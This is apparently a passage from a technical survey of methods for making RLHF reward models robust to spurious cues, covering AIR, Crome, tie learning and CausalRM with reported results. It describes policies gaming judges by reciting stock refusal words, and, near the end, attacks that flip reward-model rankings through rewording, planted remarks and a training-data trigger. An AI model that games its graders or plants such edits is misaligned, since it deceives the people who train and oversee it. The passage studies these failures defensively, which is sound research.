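$$L=\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_o-R_a)^2,$$

and the gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla L=\tfrac12\big[1-\lambda(R_o-R_a)\big]\nabla R_a+\tfrac12\big[1+\lambda(R_o-R_a)\big]\nabla R_o.$$

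When $\lambda$ times the gap exceeds 1, the first bracket is negative, so each training step includes a push that raises the anchor's loss. Suppose $R_a=0.2$, $R_o=0.7$ and $\lambda=4$, which gives $L=0.70$. A change that raises $R_a$ to 0.3 and leaves $R_o$ alone lowers $L$ to 0.66, even though the model has become worse in one context and better in neither.

Wang, Yao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists if three conditions hold: $\lambda$ exceeds one over the gap, the anchor's loss can still change, and the two gradients are not parallel. They don't prove that training follows that direction. If the skills that help with open prompts also help with checkable ones, the second term can outweigh the first.

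The same pressure makes V-REx work on sources A and B, where it removes the model's reliance on the opening phrase, a spurious cue that had lowered the loss. In the safety setting, the lower loss comes from easier prompts and better grading, so there is no spurious cue to remove. The size of the gap does not distinguish the two cases.

Their alternative, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), uses the one-sided penalty

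$$\big(R_o-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2,$$

where sg stands for "stop-gradient": training treats the current value of $R_a$ as a constant. The gradient of the penalty is $2(R_o-R_a)\nabla R_o$, which contains no push on the anchor. The anchor can still change through the ordinary training loss and because both contexts share the same network.

AIR also lowers the open reward when the open context scores better than the anchor, assuming that the model has fooled the judge. That will sometimes be right, but a model may also be better at open questions than at multiple choice. The comparison also assumes that a program's scores and a judge's scores mean the same thing.

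Wang, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and math tasks, each in several variants. They added the penalties to GRPO and to GSPO, a related reinforcement learning method. They then tested the model on new variants produced by different models and procedures. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model handled *every* new variant correctly.

| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Math |
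|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |
| GSPO | 16.7% | 19.1% | 54.9% |
| GSPO with V-REx | 12.8% | 11.8% | 45.1% |
| GSPO with AIR | 63.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |

V-REx lowered the score in five of the six comparisons, and AIR raised it in five. On variants like those in training, adding V-REx to GRPO cut the safety score from 71.2% to 35.4% but the math score only from 64.6% to 60.7%. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that a program can check most of the math variants, so there is little difference in reliability for the penalty to act on. This fits the derivation, but the scores combine all the variants of a task, so they don't directly show that the anchors got worse.

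In a harsher test, they replaced the judge for open prompts with a rule that gave full reward to any answer containing stock refusal words. GRPO alone soon earned nearly full reward but failed a stricter judge. With AIR, the model also earned high reward under the rule, but it did much better with the stricter judge. The penalty can't guarantee this improvement, because it compares only the average rewards in the two contexts. If a model behaves well in one context and recites stock words in the other, both can earn full reward, so the gap between the averages is zero and the model incurs no penalty.

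Instead of listing spurious cues, someone using AIR has to know which prompts express the same request and which grader to trust.

Invariance penalties can also help without recorded choices. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, describe their method as the first to apply invariant causal prediction to this problem mainly to recover a reward function for later use. They report that the recovered rewards perform well in a transfer setting. Varied demonstrators should help for the same reason that varied forums do, since a habit unique to one demonstrator is unlikely to be part of the goal.

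### What a tie teaches

A more direct way to add information is to state that some difference should not count. A *tie* is a pair of responses that differ in some cue but deserve the same score. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when $\Delta=0$.

In the numerical example, a tie would pair a response with a copy that has the opening phrase added. The table shows the result of adding such ties to source A.

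| Ties per preference pair | Weight on correctness | Weight on phrase | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 75% |

Accuracy jumps at about 0.71 ties per pair, where correctness begins to outweigh the phrase. The phrase's weight falls gradually and never reaches zero. Unlike the methods that compare domains, this one needs no second source or target data, but it does need someone to assert that the phrase shouldn't matter.

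### Crome: a language model writes the edits

An analyst can supply that word for one phrase, but not for every cue in a real dataset. Crome, the method of Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asks a language model what *should* count instead. It builds two kinds of extra training pair:

1. **Causal pairs.** The language model lists the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, changing as little else as it can. The better version gets the preference label.
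2. **Neutral pairs.** Two existing answers go with a new, unrelated question, and the pair gets a tie label. Neither answer is any use for that question, so whatever still distinguishes them should earn nothing.

A filter then keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The second kind of pair removes the need to name spurious cues. An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so a causal pair on its own could teach the model to favor longer answers. The second kind puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The answers still differ in length, but clarity no longer helps, so the tie discourages the model from rewarding length.

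This repair is incomplete because a reward model takes the question as input. It can learn to score all irrelevant answers alike and still reward length in relevant ones. In the numerical example, a network with one weight for the phrase on relevant questions and another on irrelevant ones could set the second to zero and leave the first at 2.20. Whether what the model learns from irrelevant answers carries over to relevant ones depends on training.

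The experiments suggest that it partly does. Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on the preference dataset UltraFeedback, using edits written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for a Bradley-Terry model built on Gemma-2-9B.

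| Reward model | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and Crome does worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. With a design that reads both responses together, Crome averaged 87.8% and RRM 82.5%. When reward models of this kind chose the best of 4 or 32 answers, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice to the ordinary model's by about two to one in both cases.

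reWordBench is a better check on spurious cues. It alters the text in 23 ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed the benchmark because its creators hadn't released it. Crome was not trained on these alterations and came out ahead on 21 of the 23. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% between the original and altered text, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead on the altered text was already present on the original.

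Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of neutral pairs. One kind rewrites the rejected answer with the chosen answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style, and another paraphrases an answer. Both depend on the rewrite leaving quality unchanged, which they acknowledge it may not. Adding any kind of neutral pair worked better than using causal pairs alone. Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and the content-matching rewrites did best on reWordBench.

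Their theorem covers an idealized version of the method in which each edit flips exactly one causal attribute. In that case, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof also assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones, which is false when a response's clarity affects its length.

Crome relies on an editing model to identify what people care about, so the quality of that model matters. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the editing model, the design that reads both responses averaged 85.2%, and its lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues read the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editing model's knowledge. That is plausible, but even the weaker editing model is three times the size of the reward model. If annotators and the editing model disagree about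 what makes a good answer, Crome trains the reward model towards the editing model's view.

### Choosing which ties to use

Extra pairs take extra training, and some of them teach nothing. Moya and colleagues derive how much a tie does in *Selective Tie Learning*. Let $m$ be the difference in score that the model currently assigns to the two tied responses, $d$ the difference in their spurious features, and $\beta$ the scale that DPO applies to its scores. In a log-linear model, the gradient of the tie's loss with respect to the spurious weights is

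$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\Big(\frac m2\Big)\,d.$$

If the model already rates the two responses in a tie equally, $m=0$ and the tie has no effect. With $\beta=1$, the first phrase tie in the numerical example has $m=2.20$ and pushes with strength 0.40. Once the phrase's weight has fallen to 0.11, the strength is about 0.03.

The full effect of a tie also depends on how the rest of the model readjusts. When cues correlate, pushing down the weight on one can raise the weight on another, so a tie can even increase the model's total reliance on spurious cues. Moya and colleagues give a formula for this effect, and in their linear simulations it predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties. The formula requires the curvature of the training loss, which takes a lot of compute to estimate for a large network. A rule that takes less compute is to pick the ties with the largest $|m|$. They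 prove that if the differences in spurious features follow a particular Gaussian distribution, no other rule based on these differences alone does better on average, to a first approximation.

They tested both rules by training Llama-3.2-1B with DPO on two tasks. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels. The better choice depends mainly on price, distance and star rating, while seven other fields, such as the building's age, are associated with the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. In the second, the safe response is always preferred, and it usually has more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 randomly chosen ties, the model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time, and the rule that needs less compute raised this to 92.1%. On the emoji task, the same change raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. On hotels, 300 ties chosen by rule gave better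 results than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as more of the pool of ties is used.

In these experiments, an analyst specified which cues were spurious. The ties swap exactly those seven hotel fields or remove those emojis, and the test reverses the same cues. The results therefore show that ties can easily remove a known cue, but not that they protect against an unknown one.

The selection rule could also backfire on ordinary text. Suppose an edit meant to shorten an answer sometimes deletes a necessary step. A good reward model will score the two versions very differently, so the rule will pick that faulty tie ahead of sound ones. This can't happen in the hotel task, where the edits are exact by design. Moya and colleagues say that natural preference data will need edits that reliably preserve quality. Crome's filter carries a similar risk because the pairs an ordinary model gets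 wrong include any the editor mislabelled, although Crome checks its edits first.

### A causal part and a non-causal part

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use neither edits nor a list of cues. Their method, CausalRM, splits the representation into a "causal" vector of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" vector of 512. Training does four things at once:

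1. The reward head, which sees only the causal vector, learns to predict the choice.
2. A second head tries to predict the choice from the non-causal vector. A gradient reversal layer, as in Ganin and colleagues' network, makes the encoder remove whatever this head relies on.
3. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from the two vectors together, which discourages the network from throwing information away.
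4. A penalty limits how much information each vector carries.

The adversary here removes information about the choice from a vector that the reward head never uses, whereas in domain-adversarial training it removes information about the domain from the vector used for prediction.

In source A, the phrase predicts 90% of choices, so the first step puts it in the causal vector. The second step removes it from the non-causal vector, and the third discourages the network from losing it altogether. Only the limit on information could remove it, but, as under marginal matching, dropping correctness would hurt prediction less. The causal vector therefore holds whatever predicts the choice in the training data, and nothing in the objective requires those features to be causal.

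Yang and colleagues prove that the causal features are recoverable, up to a transformation that loses no information. But the theorem assumes several environments that differ only in how the spurious features arise. It also assumes marginal matching, meaning that the learned causal vector has the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM trains without environment labels, and no term in its objective enforces the match. The theorem also requires the probability of every event that depends on a spurious feature to differ between at least two environments. The opening phrase violates this condition because it appears on half of the responses in every environment.

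The experiments went better than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues added a fixed prefix, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in Anthropic's preference data. In the test data, they added it with 30% probability, regardless of which response was better.

| Reward model | Accuracy on Anthropic test pairs | Accuracy on four other datasets |
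|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| MMD penalty against the named prefix | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| Limit on information only, no split | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| CausalRM without the limits on information | 46.0% | 48.0% |

CausalRM did best without being given information about the prefix, and it lost only 1.7 points on the Anthropic pairs compared with training on clean data. The limit on information alone gave two thirds of its gain over ordinary training on those pairs. Without the limits, the split and the adversary did worse than ordinary training. It isn't clear why a limit on information should suppress such a reliable cue. The test is also milder than the numerical example, because the prefix becomes uninformative instead of reversing.

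The best evidence that CausalRM responds to a real cause comes from mathematics. Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer of a solution. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the solution's score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for an ordinary reward model. The reverse edit raised the score 87% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary model. The result may not extend to dialogue, because in mathematics everyone agrees on what should determine the score. On unaltered dialogue pairs from new datasets, CausalRM's accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary training.

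### Guarantees for reward models

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) states conditions under which a reward model can provably recover the right features. The first theorem applies when the developer can measure the cue. It defines the non-spurious features as those *independent* of the cue and proves that a model can recover them up to an invertible transformation.

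On source A, correctness is more common in responses with the phrase, so this definition excludes it. The theorem suits cases where a marginal penalty is right, such as the famous company example, where correctness and the phrase are unrelated.

Its main assumption fails even there. Every event that depends on the spurious features must change in probability when the cue changes. But in the company example, the event "correct with the phrase, or wrong without it" has a probability of 50% whether or not the phrase is present. A network could record this event in place of correctness, since the event and the phrase together still describe the response completely. The result would be independence without invariance, as in the earlier example from source A. (This counterexample is not from the paper.)

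The second theorem does not require a measured cue. It uses numerical ratings from several annotators and assumes that each annotator's rating is a linear function of some of the features, plus noise. If the annotators and responses vary enough, a model can recover the features that *all* annotators use. These are the causal features if every annotator responds to every causal feature and no spurious feature affects every annotator.

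Annotators have the same role here as environments in invariant causal prediction, and the approach has a similar weakness. Ng and colleagues say that a spurious factor everyone considers would be indistinguishable from a true cause, so bullet points would be treated as a cause if all annotators liked them. Accuracy would be excluded if some annotators couldn't check it. Technical language would be kept if experts liked it and everyone else disliked it, because both groups respond to it. Their practical method and experiments cover only the case where the cue is measured.

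### Edits that keep the meaning

All these methods should help a reward model pass the editing test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, but the study did not test any of them. Two of the four models it tested had top results on RewardBench, the benchmark where Crome's gains are clearest, and one had safety training.

One kind of edit repeatedly rewords the parts of a response that the reward model is most sensitive to, until the ranking flips. Another adds a stock remark to each response, praising the worse answer and warning about the better one. A third uses a trigger that an attacker planted in the training data. These edits reversed the rankings of every model, including the one with safety training. The study kept only edits that succeeded on pairs the model had first ranked correctly, so it doesn't show how often they work. A warning also isn't clearly neutral, since a reader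 who can't check an answer might reasonably heed it.

The study also tested a way to repair the models without retraining them. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1, a classifier could identify reworded pairs from these features with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% from the original vector. A learned correction to the scores, trained on edits of the same kind, restored the right ranking for 81.3% of the pairs with stock remarks but only 20.5% of the reworded pairs. A stock remark is a single cue, like the opening phrase or an emoji, so one adjustment can cancel it. Rewording spreads small changes over many features, and detecting it doesn't show which response was better.
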